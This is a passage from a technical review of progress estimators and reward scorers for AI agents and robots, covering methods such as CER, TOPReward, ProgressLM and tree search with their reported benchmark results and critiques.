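In the Sokoban experiment, this mismatch hurt selection, which beat random choice by only 4.1 points when the base model replaced the true reference. Averaging the weights of the base and final models gave a substitute that recovered about 60% of the lost performance. On Airline, the same averaging mostly made predictions worse, but a merging method designed to reduce conflicts between the two sets of weights improved them.

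The proof also assumes that training found the best possible policy. No real training run finds it, and outsiders can't check how close a run came. Some algorithms clip the policy's updates instead of using a KL penalty. Oh and colleagues prove that if clipping keeps every probability within a small percentage of the reference, the KL divergence stays small. But clipping usually limits the change from the policy that generated the latest batch, and many small changes can add up to a large one. A small divergence also doesn't give the trained policy the exponential form that the derivation uses.

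Q* is the expected reward under whatever the developer trained for, which may be mathematics, code or human preferences. Perhaps the largest gap is that the theorem does not establish whether an action with a high Q* also helps with a task such as buying pasta on WebShop. Only experiments can show that, and the BFCL and AgentDojo results show that the link is not always useful.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied a related kind of scorer in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained two kinds of reward model on the same preference data, one that adds a scoring head to the language model and one that uses the log ratio. The log-ratio models relied more on the exact words and did worse when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, because learning to prefer one wording can leave the score of an equivalent wording unchanged or even lower it. Two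 agents that make the same tool call with different explanations might therefore get different scores.

On new domains such as mathematics and code, however, the log-ratio models did as well as the others or better. Razin and colleagues also showed that such a model can recognise solutions it cannot produce. In a task that required finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start, their model distinguished right answers from wrong ones 99.3% of the time but never generated a right one. A weak agent's log ratios could therefore still be informative. These models learned from preferences, so the results may not fully apply to models trained with reinforcement learning.

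### Contextual Early Reward

Yao, Zeng and colleagues, in *Before the Rollout Ends*, designed CER to predict whether an unfinished coding attempt will pass its tests. It is a prompted judge with two additions, since it compares several attempts side by side and consults lessons from earlier tasks. One round has five steps:

1. The agent produces eight continuations of 20 steps each, at first from the start of the task and later from the most promising points so far.
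2. A keyword search retrieves the six most relevant lessons from an experience bank.
3. A language model reads the continuations and the lessons, then writes up to six criteria, called rubrics, on which the continuations differ. Each rubric has a weight and a description of what earns each score from 1 to 5.
4. The model scores each continuation on each rubric and has to cite evidence from the log before giving the number.
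5. A program computes the weighted average. If continuations tie, the model writes more rubrics to separate them.

The rubrics are specific. For example, one for a bug in Django's cache says that the code must not crash or delete a valid entry when a query returns no row.

The score of a prefix h is

s(h) = Σ w_k r_k(h) / Σ w_k

where r_k(h) is the score on rubric k, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and w_k is its weight. In a made-up example, the rubrics are finding the cause of the bug (weight 2), reproducing it (weight 1) and keeping the edit small (weight 1). Attempt A scores 1, 0.25 and 0.5, and attempt B scores 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The averages are 0.69 for A and 0.63 for B. With equal weights, B would win by 0.67 to 0.58, so the weights matter as well as the criteria.

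Ideally, s(h) would equal the agent's chance of success from that point, but Yao and colleagues point out that scores in the correct order are enough for selection. Adding the same amount to every score in a group doesn't affect the choice, and neither does changing the gaps between scores, as long as the order stays the same. If the true chances are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 and the scores are 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, the program still picks the third attempt. This is why CER can choose well among attempts of equal length even though its scores drift upwards as attempts get longer.

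The lessons do depend on test results. The researchers looked for groups of earlier attempts that included both passes and failures, and where the judge had ordered fewer than half of the pass-fail pairs correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol then used the outcomes to write a lesson about what the judge had missed, including when to apply the lesson and when to ignore it. They added the lesson to the bank only if it improved the judge's ordering of that same group. When the agent works on a task, the search excludes lessons from that task but can use lessons from the rest of the benchmark.

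### Selection results on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. Yao and colleagues tested CER with two agents, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Qwen3.6-27B, each of which also wrote the rubrics and judged its own attempts. The table shows the percentage of selected attempts that passed the tests.

| Method | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
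| Random choice | 58.6 | 64.5 |
| OpenHands critic, after 20 steps | 57.8 | 64.2 |
| OpenHands critic, at its best cutoff | 60.4 | 64.6 |
| SWE-RM, complete attempts | 61.6 | 67.6 |
| Adaptive Rubrics, complete attempts | 63.4 | 69.4 |
| CER, after 20 steps | 64.8 | 68.6 |
| CER, after 60 steps | 67.6 | 71.4 |
| Perfect selector, complete attempts | 76.2 | 78.6 |

Adaptive Rubrics, a baseline the researchers built, also writes rubrics for each group, but it has no experience bank and waits until the attempts are complete. CER beats it by 4.2 points (21 tasks) with Nemotron and 2.0 points (10 tasks) with Qwen. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these results because repeating the whole experiment would cost too much.

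The two methods also choose from different attempts. Adaptive Rubrics picks from eight independent attempts. By step 60, CER has picked the best continuations three times and spent further effort on those, so its lead reflects search as well as better scoring. The 20-step result is closer to a pure test of scoring because it involves a single choice among eight continuations. At that point, CER is 1.4 points ahead with Nemotron and 0.8 behind with Qwen, which is still a good result for a judge given only the first 20 steps. With Nemotron, it also takes about 15% of the tokens.

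Some attempts finish before the 60-step limit. With Qwen, all eight attempts were still running at step 60 in only 17 of the 500 tasks. On tasks where every Nemotron attempt was still running, CER led Adaptive Rubrics by about 2 points at each cutoff.

After 20 steps, the OpenHands critic does slightly worse than random choice with both agents, even though it is a supervised predictor trained on coding attempts, with temporal-difference labels derived from test results. At its best cutoff, it gains 1.8 points with Nemotron and nothing with Qwen. Yao and colleagues attribute such failures to changes in the agent and the software around it, which is consistent with the weak transfer of the predictors trained on RewardPrediction.

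However, the comparison is uneven because CER's bank came from these agents' own attempts at this benchmark, while the critic's training data came from elsewhere. A critic trained on the same attempts might do much better. The result is therefore better evidence about using an old critic with a new agent than about supervised prediction in general.

### Training on unfinished attempts

For training, Yao and colleagues switched to a fixed set of rubrics for each task, written in advance by GPT-5.6 Sol, because rubrics that a fairly weak model wrote during training gave too poor a signal. GPT-5.6 Sol could see earlier attempts at the task and their test results. A program then adjusted the rubric weights to match those results as closely as possible, which raised the share of held-out pairs ordered correctly from 66.4% to 72.9%. Accuracy on new attempts would probably be lower, because the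 attempts in the held-out pairs also appeared in the pairs used for adjustment.

The agent, Qwen3.5-9B, trained on 250 tasks and was tested on 200 others in each of three splits of the benchmark. CER stopped each training attempt after 40 steps and used GPT-5.6 Luna to score it with the rubrics. The comparison method, TMax, ran every attempt to the end and used the real test results as the reward.

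| Training | Test tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 44.5 |
| TMax | 49.7 |
| TMax, learning only from the first 40 steps | 49.8 |
| CER | 51.6 |

CER also used 52.7% fewer tokens during training, not counting those used for the earlier attempts and for writing the rubrics. The margin of 1.9 points is about four tasks out of 200, and the published intervals cover variation between test attempts but not between training runs. On one split, CER solved 48.1% of tasks with a 10-step limit, 48.3% with 20, 49.8% with 30 and 52.7% with 40, compared with 49.7% for TMax. In a typical attempt, the agent starts editing at step 22 and testing its edits at step 28, so the shorter limits often cut off the most useful evidence.

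The rubric scores agree only moderately with the tests. Among 21,938 pairs of attempts where one did better on the tests, the rubrics gave the better one a higher score 60.9% of the time.

Training may still work partly because the rubrics provide a signal where the tests provide none. In 43.8% of the groups that CER sampled, all eight attempts would have passed or all would have failed, so a pass-or-fail reward could not have separated them. CER still trained on most of these groups because the attempts differed on the rubrics. Random scoring errors also tend to average out over many groups, but systematic errors don't, and pairwise agreement is not enough to distinguish the two.

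The comparison may also favour CER because the task set was small. The original TMax work trained on 14,600 tasks, and with only 250 its progress stopped early. With many tasks of suitable difficulty, fewer groups would have identical outcomes, so the extra signal would help less.

### Does experience from the same benchmark count as zero-shot?

The training version of CER still uses labels for the task, because its written rubrics come from test results for the tasks the agent trains on.

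The selection version is harder to classify, but CER is best described as a lightly supervised method that stores its labels as text. This version changes no weights and never sees a result for the task at hand. But its lessons contain sample rubrics from solved cases, so it isn't zero-shot in the prompting sense. It isn't zero-shot in the transfer sense either, because the lessons come from the same benchmark, 12 projects and agent. Between 51% and 60% of the retrieved lessons come from the same project as the task, compared with about 26% if the search picked other tasks at random.

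The labels seem to account for only part of its success. On a sample of 100 tasks, removing the bank lowered the average success rate from 67.0% to 65.8% with Nemotron and from 74.8% to 72.5% with Qwen. Keeping the bank but judging each continuation separately lowered the rate more, by 4.0 points with Nemotron and 3.0 with Qwen. So a version without the bank, which would be zero-shot in both senses, keeps most of the benefit.

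A bank built from another agent's attempts can also lower an agent's success rate. With lessons from Nemotron's attempts, Qwen's success rate was 5 to 7 points lower than with its own bank and 3 to 5 points lower than with no bank. Lessons from Qwen, the stronger agent, improved Nemotron's results by 1 or 2 points. With 100 tasks, the smaller differences could be noise, but Qwen's success rate dropped at every cutoff, which suggests testing a bank before using it with a new agent.

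Progress advantage fits the term better, since it uses no results from the benchmark except to choose the rule. However, WebShop and BFCL are public, so a model could have practised on the same or similar tasks during its reinforcement learning. This is hard to check because developers keep most of their training data secret. Olmo3 would be a good model for checking it, since its developers publish much more about how they trained it.

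Yao and colleagues did not test whether a CER bank built from one set of projects works on another. If its lessons concern habits that matter in any project, such as not ignoring a failed test, they should transfer. If they mostly describe how Django works, a team with a private codebase would have to collect its own attempts and test results before using CER.

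## Can vision-language models judge progress from images and video?

A vision-language model takes images or video as well as text, so it can estimate progress for a robot that has no text description of its surroundings. But moving from text to images loses information. AlfWorld's log records that the agent heated the potato, and StateFactory can store that fact as an attribute. A photograph of a robot holding a potato in front of a closed microwave could show the moment before or after heating, and these moments have progress labels of 0.50 and 0.67 in the earlier example.

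Sparsely sampled frames can also miss small events, such as a precise alignment or an unstable grasp, as Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey of progress models for robots.

### Placing one image within a demonstration

*ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian et al., 2026) tested whether a model can estimate progress from a single image and a demonstration of the task. The benchmark contains 3,325 images from 240 recorded trajectories on four robots: two single arms, a two-armed robot and a humanoid. The demonstration is either a series of key frames or a list of written steps, each with its progress percentage. The model gives a percentage for the new image, or "n/a" if the image doesn't match the demonstration.

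They also tried a two-stage procedure. The model finds the demonstration step closest to the image, then compares the image with that step alone to judge whether the robot is before or past it. In one example, a robot is stacking plates. The model picks the seventh key frame, describes the plates as not quite stacked yet, and estimates progress at 76%. The correct answer is 80%.

An untrained model can follow this procedure from a prompt. The researchers also trained a small model, ProgressLM-3B, on 25,000 written examples of the procedure and then with reinforcement learning on about 20,000 more. The paper says it tested 14 models, and its results list 13 untrained ones. The table shows four of these, first with direct answers and then with the two-stage prompt. Lower error and higher rank correlation are better.

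| Model | Error, key frames | Rank correlation, key frames | Error, written steps | Rank correlation, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.9 → 18.3 | 0.89 → 0.89 | 23.6 → 20.8 | 0.56 → 0.60 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 20.2 → 22.0 | 0.81 → 0.87 | 25.1 → 23.8 | 0.52 → 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 27.0 → 24.5 | 0.60 → 0.78 | 38.9 → 26.4 | 0.42 → 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32.2 → 40.5 | 0.33 → 0.31 | 45.9 → 43.2 | 0.08 → 0.16 |
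| ProgressLM-3B (trained) | 13.8 | 0.90 | 21.2 | 0.64 |

The prompt lowered the error of only 5 of the 13 untrained models with key frames, but 10 of them with written steps. Some of the gain with written steps may come from models declining to answer on hard images. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, went from answering every answerable question to declining 29% of them.

Training helped much more, cutting the 3-billion-parameter model's error from 32.2 to 13.8 with key frames. The trained model and GPT-5 order images almost equally well, so the trained model's advantage is mainly that its scores are better scaled. With written steps, GPT-5 and the two-stage prompt have a slightly lower error than the trained model.

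Written steps are harder because they describe actions, and the model has to work out the resulting state. In one cooking task, the robot handles the lid of a pot in both step 1 and step 4. The model can't tell which step an image of the lid shows unless it works out that the robot took a pumpkin out of the pot in between.

Models also estimate progress less accurately when the image and the key frames come from different camera viewpoints. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's error rose from 16.8 to 30.9 and GPT-5's from 14.6 to 20.5. The trained model's error rose from 10.3 to 15.2, and it wrongly declined to score about 12% of the images.

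### Reading a probability instead of a number

Many of the untrained models gave most images one of a few values, such as 0%, 50% or 100%, much as text judges do. *TOPReward* avoids written numbers altogether, on the hypothesis that open models understand a video better than they can express in digits. It works in three steps:

1. A program cuts the video into prefixes of increasing length.
2. For each prefix, a prompt states that the video shows a robot completing the instruction and asks whether the statement is true.
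3. The model writes nothing. The program reads the probability that the next word would be "True" and uses its logarithm as the score.

r_t = log p(True | prefix up to t, instruction)

To draw a progress curve from 0 to 1, the program rescales the scores within each video:

s_t = (r_t − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

Suppose the probability of "True" is 0.01, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.60 at four points in a successful attempt. The rescaled scores are 0, 0.39, 0.73 and 1. In a failed attempt, the probabilities might be 0.01, 0.012, 0.015 and 0.02, which become 0, 0.26, 0.58 and 1. Both rescaled curves rise from 0 to 1, so only the raw scores can show that the second attempt failed. Rescaling also requires the whole video, so a robot in the middle of a task can use only the raw score.

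The main comparison is with Generative Value Learning (GVL), which shuffles a video's frames and prompts the model to write a percentage for each. The first test set has 20 episodes from each of 33 robot datasets in the Open X-Embodiment collection. The second, ManiRewardBench, is new and has 497 successful episodes of 113 tasks. Robometer, the supervised predictor trained on over a million trajectories, serves as a reference.

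| Method and model | Correlation with time, Open X | Mean error, Open X | Correlation with time, ManiRewardBench | Mean error, ManiRewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GVL, Molmo2-8B | −0.02 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| TOPReward, Molmo2-8B | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| GVL, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| GVL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 | 0.22 | – | – |
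| TOPReward, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.32 | – | – |
| Robometer-4B (trained) | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.16 |

On open models, TOPReward's probability is a far better estimate of progress than the number the model writes, but on Gemini 2.5 Pro the written number does better. A likely reason is that Gemini's interface adds a chat format to every prompt. Adding such a format to Qwen3-VL-8B's prompts lowered its correlation from 0.95 to 0.50 on three parts of ManiRewardBench. TOPReward is therefore best suited to open models, where the user controls the exact prompt and can read the probabilities.

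These correlations are weak evidence on their own, because an estimate that only tracked elapsed time would score 1. GVL shuffles the frames to hide their order, but TOPReward scores progressively longer prefixes of the video, so a model could raise its score with length alone. TOPReward checks for this by pairing successful videos with instructions for other tasks. The average raw score fell from −1.68 to −5.04, meaning the typical probability of "True" fell from about 19% to 0.6%. The score clearly depends on the instruction, at least at the end of a video.

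The method can also detect success. On 150 successful and 129 failed attempts, a version with additional prompts had an AUROC of 0.94 with Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.97 with the 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.93 for Robometer and 0.73 for GVL. But the researchers used a few labels to choose the word "True", which they picked because it showed a clear gap between successes and failures.

### When the current frame is not enough

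Most of these test tasks show their progress on camera. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ProgressCompass*, selected 24 robot tasks where it depends on earlier events, with five recorded episodes of each. The tasks have three kinds of difficulty, and a single task can have more than one:

- State recall: a fact that matters is no longer visible. A robot has to move identical red blocks to a green mat and back to their original places, but once a block is on the mat, nothing shows where it came from.
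- Sequence tracking: the steps have a fixed order, and the frame does not show which ones are done. A robot inserting the second of three tubes looks much like one inserting the first.
- Recurrence disambiguation: the same event happens several times. A robot that has to press a button eight times looks the same at every press.

An estimator that uses only the current frame can't distinguish stages of a task that look identical, which limits its accuracy. If two identical-looking frames have progress of 0.2 and 0.8, the estimator must give both the same score, so its average error on them is at least 0.3, half the difference between them.

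Access to the history doesn't guarantee a better answer, because many estimators sample only a few frames from it and can miss an important event between them. The episodes average about 600 frames. An estimator that drew eight frames at random from an episode of that length would miss a 15-frame event about 82% of the time.

The researchers ran five existing estimators on all 120 episodes. Four are supervised predictors, and the fifth is TOPReward with Molmo2-4B. In the block task, estimated progress fell each time a block returned to its place. In the tube task, it reached 78% after one of three tubes. In the button task, it stayed level through all eight presses.

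To give each estimator the right context, they then cut the episodes into subtasks by hand and replaced the full instruction with one for the current subtask. The table shows the mean error in points out of 100. In the middle column, the score for each subtask starts from the subtask's true position in the whole task. In the last column, it starts from the estimator's score at the end of the previous subtask.

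| Estimator | No context | Context and true position | Context, own position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine | 15.6 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| ProgressLM-3B | 18.0 | 4.2 | 16.7 |
| VLAC | 24.4 | 4.5 | 17.1 |
| Robometer-4B | 25.4 | 4.9 | 11.4 |
| TOPReward | 31.0 | 6.7 | 9.4 |

When the estimators are given the true position, their errors fall by 77% to 82%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the estimators are capable but "lost without the right context". This is too generous, because the true position already contains most of the answer. The episodes average 4.6 subtasks, so a scorer that ignored the video and always answered "halfway through the current subtask" would be off by about a quarter of a subtask, or 5.4 points. Four of the estimators do only slightly better, and TOPReward does worse. The experiment shows more about how much accuracy depends on knowing the current step than about how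 well the models judge progress within it.

ProgressCompass finds the current step automatically. One general-purpose model names the next step and describes what the camera should show once that step is done. Robometer scores the frames since the step began. A second general-purpose model uses three of those frames to check whether the step is complete. A text-only controller keeps the plan. ProgressCompass uses all of these models without further training.

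This arrangement reduced Robometer's error from 25.4 to 9.3 and raised its correlation with time from 0.53 to 0.93. When the checking model no longer received the description of the expected result, the error rose to 17.5, and the number of episodes that stalled on an unconfirmed step rose from 7 to 40.

Another test cut videos short, so that the correct final score was well below 100. TOPReward's curves were off by 50.3 points on average, Robometer's by 32.7 and ProgressCompass's by 7.3. TOPReward's error comes largely from rescaling, which stretches even an unfinished attempt over the full range from 0 to 100. The test set had only 15 altered cases, divided among three kinds of mismatch. TOPReward's results also probably understate what the method can do, because it ran on a smaller Molmo2 model than in its own paper, where Molmo2 did much worse than Qwen3-VL.

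### Carrying the past forward

A model can also keep its own record of earlier events. *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces R²VLM, which keeps this record in words. It processes a video in clips of two or four seconds. With each clip, it receives the list of completed and remaining steps that it wrote after the previous one, updates the list, and then estimates progress as a percentage. It may split, merge or reorder steps if the plan doesn't match what happens. In one example, the video shows someone washing spinach, which the model's first plan did not include, so the model revises the list.

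The training labels count completed steps and assume steady progress within each one:

p = 100 × (k/n + f/n)

Here k of the n steps are complete and f is the fraction of the current step's time that has passed. Heating the potato is the fourth of six steps, so halfway through it, progress is 100 × (3/6 + 0.5/6), or about 58%.

To stop the model from raising its score whenever something happens, the researchers paired some videos with a false instruction that matches only the first few steps shown. If the false task has six steps and the video shows only the first two, the label rises to 33% and stays there.

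The base model is Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Training started with written reasoning and then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded accurate scores and gave a bonus when the error was smaller than on the previous clip. Removing this bonus raised the error on ALFRED, a set of simulated household tasks, from 2.19 to 2.42 points.

On the same test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's error was 16.3 and GPT-5's was 18.4. A version of GVL trained on the same data had an error of 6.2, so training accounts for most of the gain. On Ego4D, which contains real first-person videos of people, R²VLM's error was 19.3 and GPT-5's was 25.0. Always answering 50 gives an error of 25 if labels are spread evenly from 0 to 100. No untrained model did better than that on Ego4D.

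Short clips also keep response time steady. A version that received the whole video took longer to respond, almost in proportion to the video's length, and was less accurate on longer videos. But mistakes in the written list can carry forward, as can mistakes in StateFactory's descriptions.

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces REMORA, a model that stores the past in eight memory vectors per camera instead of text and updates them with each new frame. On a parcel-handling task, versions without this memory that received four frames from the last 0.1, 1 or 3 seconds had errors of 1.49, 1.20 and 1.14 points, respectively. With the memory, the error was 1.10. A longer history helped, but on this task the memory was only slightly more accurate than four frames from the last three seconds.

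REMORA also predicts a probability for each level of progress, which matters when a frame fits two stages. If it gives 45% to a progress of 0.3 and 55% to 0.7, the average is 0.52, which matches neither. REMORA instead picks the peak closest to its previous estimate. On a task with medicine bottles, where 25 of the 120 test episodes include a mistake and a recovery, this gave an error of 3.3 points, compared with 6.0 when using the median. SARM, an earlier predictor trained on the same labels, had an error of 3.5 and ordered the frames slightly better.

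The labels in this study fall when the robot makes a mistake, such as dropping a bottle. Wang and colleagues therefore correlate the estimates with these labels instead of with time. The labels are still approximate, because a dropped bottle can undo a whole stage at once, but the labels fall no faster than they rose before the mistake.

### Do trained estimators transfer to new robots and tasks?

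Small trained models make smaller errors than much larger prompted ones within the domain they were trained on, as R²VLM does on ALFRED. To test transfer, its developers skipped the reinforcement learning stage, trained one version on ALFRED and another on Ego4D, and tested each on both datasets. The table also includes the two commercial models. Its last two columns show the error in the estimated change in progress from one clip to the next, which matters when that change is used as a reward.

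| Training data | Error, ALFRED | Error, Ego4D | Error in change, ALFRED | Error in change, Ego4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 27.9 | 28.3 | 10.6 | 10.1 |
| ALFRED | 2.8 | 25.0 | 2.3 | 5.9 |
| Ego4D | 19.6 | 23.0 | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| Both | 3.0 | 22.7 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| None (GPT-5) | 18.4 | 25.0 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
| None (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 16.3 | 28.2 | 17.4 | 16.7 |

A base model trained on one domain always does better on the other than the same model without that training. But the model trained on Ego4D has a larger error on ALFRED than either commercial model, and the one trained on ALFRED only ties with GPT-5 on Ego4D. This resembles the results for text agents, where trained predictors lost most of their advantage outside their domain.

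Changes between clips transfer much better. With about ten clips per video, a model that never changed its answer would have an error of roughly 10 in the last two columns. The commercial models have larger errors than that because their scores fluctuate from clip to clip, while both transferred models have smaller ones. The ability to update a list seems to carry over to new domains even when the overall level of the score does not.

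*ProgressLM* also tests its trained model on human hands instead of robots, using 587 images from 129 tasks. With key frames as the demonstration, the model's error was 15.5, close to its error on robots and lower than the 19.7 of Qwen3-VL-32B, the best large untrained model in this test. With written steps, its error was 30.9 and Qwen3-VL-32B's was 23.4. The paper reports that the trained model had the lowest average error, but its table gives 23.2 for that model and 21.5 for Qwen3-VL-32B. Key frames probably make transfer easier because they show the new hands and objects, so the model only has to match pictures.

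There is less evidence about how well these models work on new robots. All four robots in the ProgressLM benchmark also appear in its training data, though the tasks differ, and REMORA has been run on only one robot. According to *TOPReward*, the paper on RoboReward, another trained model, reports clear performance gaps between robots and between camera views, and Robo-Dopamine needs new demonstrations for each new task.

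Robometer's much broader training data seems to help it order frames well across the four robot platforms of ManiRewardBench, but Robometer responds less to the instruction than TOPReward does. A test with 20 videos and 20 instructions measured the share of each method's total score that went to the correct pairs, after adjusting for videos and instructions that score high in general. The share was 15% for Robometer and 42% for TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-8B, where chance is 5%. Robometer could therefore give a high score to a robot that smoothly does the wrong task.

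Most of these comparisons used untrained models from 2025. Newer models are better at judging computer-use runs and may also have narrowed the gap on video, but none of these studies tested a model as recent as GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

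## Do better estimates lead to better plans?

A planner can use a progress estimate to compare the next few actions, whole attempts, or futures that a world model predicts. Each use tests the estimate differently, and a scorer that helps with one can hurt performance in another.

### Re-ranking the next few actions

Shen and colleagues added StateFactory to ReAct, a common agent design in which a language model writes a short thought and then an action. The combined agent chooses each action in four steps:

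1. A prompt asks the model to shortlist the most promising of the valid actions. The shortlist has three actions in AlfWorld and BlocksWorld and five in ScienceWorld, which offers many more.
2. StateFactory describes the state that each shortlisted action would lead to and scores it against the goal.
3. A program computes a reward for each action: the score after it, minus the score before it, minus a penalty λ if the action is a repetition.
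4. The program adds these rewards to the agent's prompt, and the model makes the final choice.

The last step matters because the rewards alone can favor the wrong action. In the earlier worked example of StateFactory's scoring, which used invented similarities, the score is 0.45 when the agent stands at the countertop holding the cold potato. Walking to the microwave or the dining table leaves the score unchanged, so both actions get a reward of 0. Putting the potato back on the countertop raises the score to 0.50, so an agent that always took the highest reward would do that unless the repetition penalty cancelled the gain. A language model can infer that the potato still needs heating and choose a different action.

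The table shows success rates in percent.

| Environment | ReAct | ReAct with StateFactory |
|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld | 34.33 | 55.97 |
| ScienceWorld | 22.63 | 35.03 |
| BlocksWorld | 85.00 | 93.00 |

The AlfWorld figures match 46 and 75 successes on 134 tasks, a gain too large to be chance.

The cause of the gains is harder to identify, because the two agents differ in more than the progress score. The shortlisting prompt includes advice to avoid loops and, in BlocksWorld, to free blocked blocks first. In ScienceWorld, it includes a warning that focusing on the wrong object loses 100 points. Shen and colleagues credit the reward signal with getting the agent out of reasoning "deadlocks", but a rule against repeating actions could do that without any estimate of progress. The extra computation may also help. With three candidates and three StateFactory prompts for each, the agent makes up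 to 11 model calls per action, while plain ReAct makes one.

Shen and colleagues didn't test these parts separately in the main results or the appendix. They also didn't try the same agent with a prompted judge or a trained predictor in place of StateFactory. The results therefore show that the full system beats plain ReAct, but not how much of the gain comes from StateFactory or whether a more accurate estimator would do better.

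The BlocksWorld results give some reason to doubt that better estimates lead to better plans. StateFactory's estimates are at their worst there, and clearly worse than a prompted judge's, but the agent still failed half as often when it used them.

The appendix also does not specify how the agent determines the result of each candidate action. If it tries the actions in a copy of the environment, it sees every true result before it acts, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. The success rates already include the effect of prediction errors if a language model predicts the results instead.

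### Choosing among eight attempts

ToolPRMBench tests more directly whether better scorers produce better results. Li and colleagues used different models as the scorer in a best-of-8 search on GTA and BFCL, then compared the gain from searching with each model to that model's accuracy on ToolPRMBench's pairs of actions. More accurate scorers consistently produced larger gains. Scorers with accuracy below 50% often made the agent perform worse than it did without search.

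As a simplified example, suppose an agent succeeds half the time and a scorer chooses between two of its attempts. Both succeed 25% of the time and both fail 25% of the time, so the choice matters only in the remaining 50%. If the scorer picks the success in 30% of those cases, which is untrained Qwen3-4B's accuracy on BFCL pairs, the agent's success rate is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.30, or 40%. This is worse than the 50% it would get from a single attempt. With ToolPRM-GRPO's BFCL accuracy of 86%, the rate is 68%.

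Even the commercial models scored below 50% on BFCL, so a strong general model is not necessarily a reliable scorer. A few dozen labelled pairs from the actual tools would be worth collecting before running a search.

### Tree search with a world model

Monte Carlo tree search looks further ahead. It builds a tree in which each node is a state and each branch is an action. In each of many repeated cycles, it starts from the current state and follows promising branches to a state it has not explored. A world model predicts what an action there would lead to, and the estimator scores the predicted state. The search uses this score to update the average score of every branch on the path. When the search budget runs out, the agent takes the best action from the current state, often the one with the most visits.

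At each node, a widely used rule called PUCT, known from the Go program AlphaGo, picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + C × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average score of the states reached so far through action a. P(s, a) is a prior, the probability that the language model gives action a before any search. N(s, a) is the number of visits to that action, and N(s) is the total for all actions in state s. The second term is a bonus for likely actions with few visits, and the constant C scales it.

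In the invented example below, the agent holds the cold potato and the search has visited this state 16 times, so √N(s) is 4. The estimator overrates walking to the dining table because the walk brings the potato closer to its destination.

| Action | Q | P | Visits | Total, C = 0.5 | Total, C = 1 | Total, C = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to dining table | 0.60 | 0.3 | 10 | **0.65** | 0.71 | 0.87 |
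| Walk to microwave | 0.48 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.61 | **0.75** | 1.15 |
| Open a drawer | 0.05 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.65 | **1.55** |

With C at 1, the search goes to the microwave, although the dining table has the higher average. If the world model then predicts a hot potato and the estimator scores that state at 0.75, the microwave's average rises to (5 × 0.48 + 0.75) / 6, or 0.525. With C at 0.5, the search returns to the dining table, and with C at 2.5 it opens the drawer.

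The choice of C can matter more than the quality of the estimates. In *LLM-First Search*, Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu (2025) had GPT-4o supply the priors and state scores for a PUCT search. On 4×4 Sudoku, the search solved 100% of puzzles with C at 0.5, 2% with C at 1 and none with C at 2.5. In Countdown, where the player combines five numbers to reach a target, it solved 60%, 62% and 60% at the same three settings. Sudoku needs many more moves than Countdown, so a search that keeps switching branches may never reach the end of a branch.

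Replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model, lowered the Sudoku result at the best setting from 100% to 91%. Herr and colleagues suspect that o3-mini overestimates the value of states, but they didn't test this. Their own method drops the formula and lets the model choose, after each move, whether to continue or go back to the highest-scoring action it has not tried. With o3-mini, this method solved 79% of Countdown puzzles with seven numbers, compared with 41% for the PUCT search. The test sets were small, apparently about 19 puzzles of each type with five attempts at each.

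StateFactory's only evidence on tree search is the single trace of the CD and desk lamp task described earlier, in which Shen and colleagues used a Llama-based world model. The agent succeeded in 13 actions, but it saw the CD after the first action and didn't pick it up until action 12. Taking the CD immediately would have shortened the same route to about eight actions. The appendix gives no success rate for the tree search, no comparison with another scorer and no selection formula.

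Two details weaken the example further. Errors in the world model accumulate over longer predictions, so the search looks only one step ahead, which makes it close to re-ranking with predicted outcomes. The world-model prompt in the appendix also lists hidden facts about the room, including the contents of a closed drawer, so a planner can find objects without searching for them.

### How accurate does the scorer have to be?

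Chen, White and colleagues (2024) quantified this in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* by comparing tree search with re-ranking, which here meant generating five complete solutions and keeping the one with the highest score. The tasks were school mathematics and translating questions into database queries. Both are reasoning tasks in which the model writes a program, unlike household or web tasks, where each action changes the environment.

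They controlled accuracy by starting with a scorer that had access to the right answer and randomly flipping some of its scores. Re-ranking improved steadily as accuracy rose. Tree search did worse than re-ranking at accuracies up to 80%, then improved sharply at 90% and overtook it. They concluded that tree search needs a scorer with at least 90% accuracy to be worthwhile.

The design of their search helps explain the threshold. The search gives a partial program the highest score among its completions. Suppose all five completions of a bad step are wrong. If the scorer judges each one with 90% accuracy and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets a high score is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. At 80% accuracy, it is 67%. Tree search is exposed to this kind of error at every step, but re-ranking is exposed only once.

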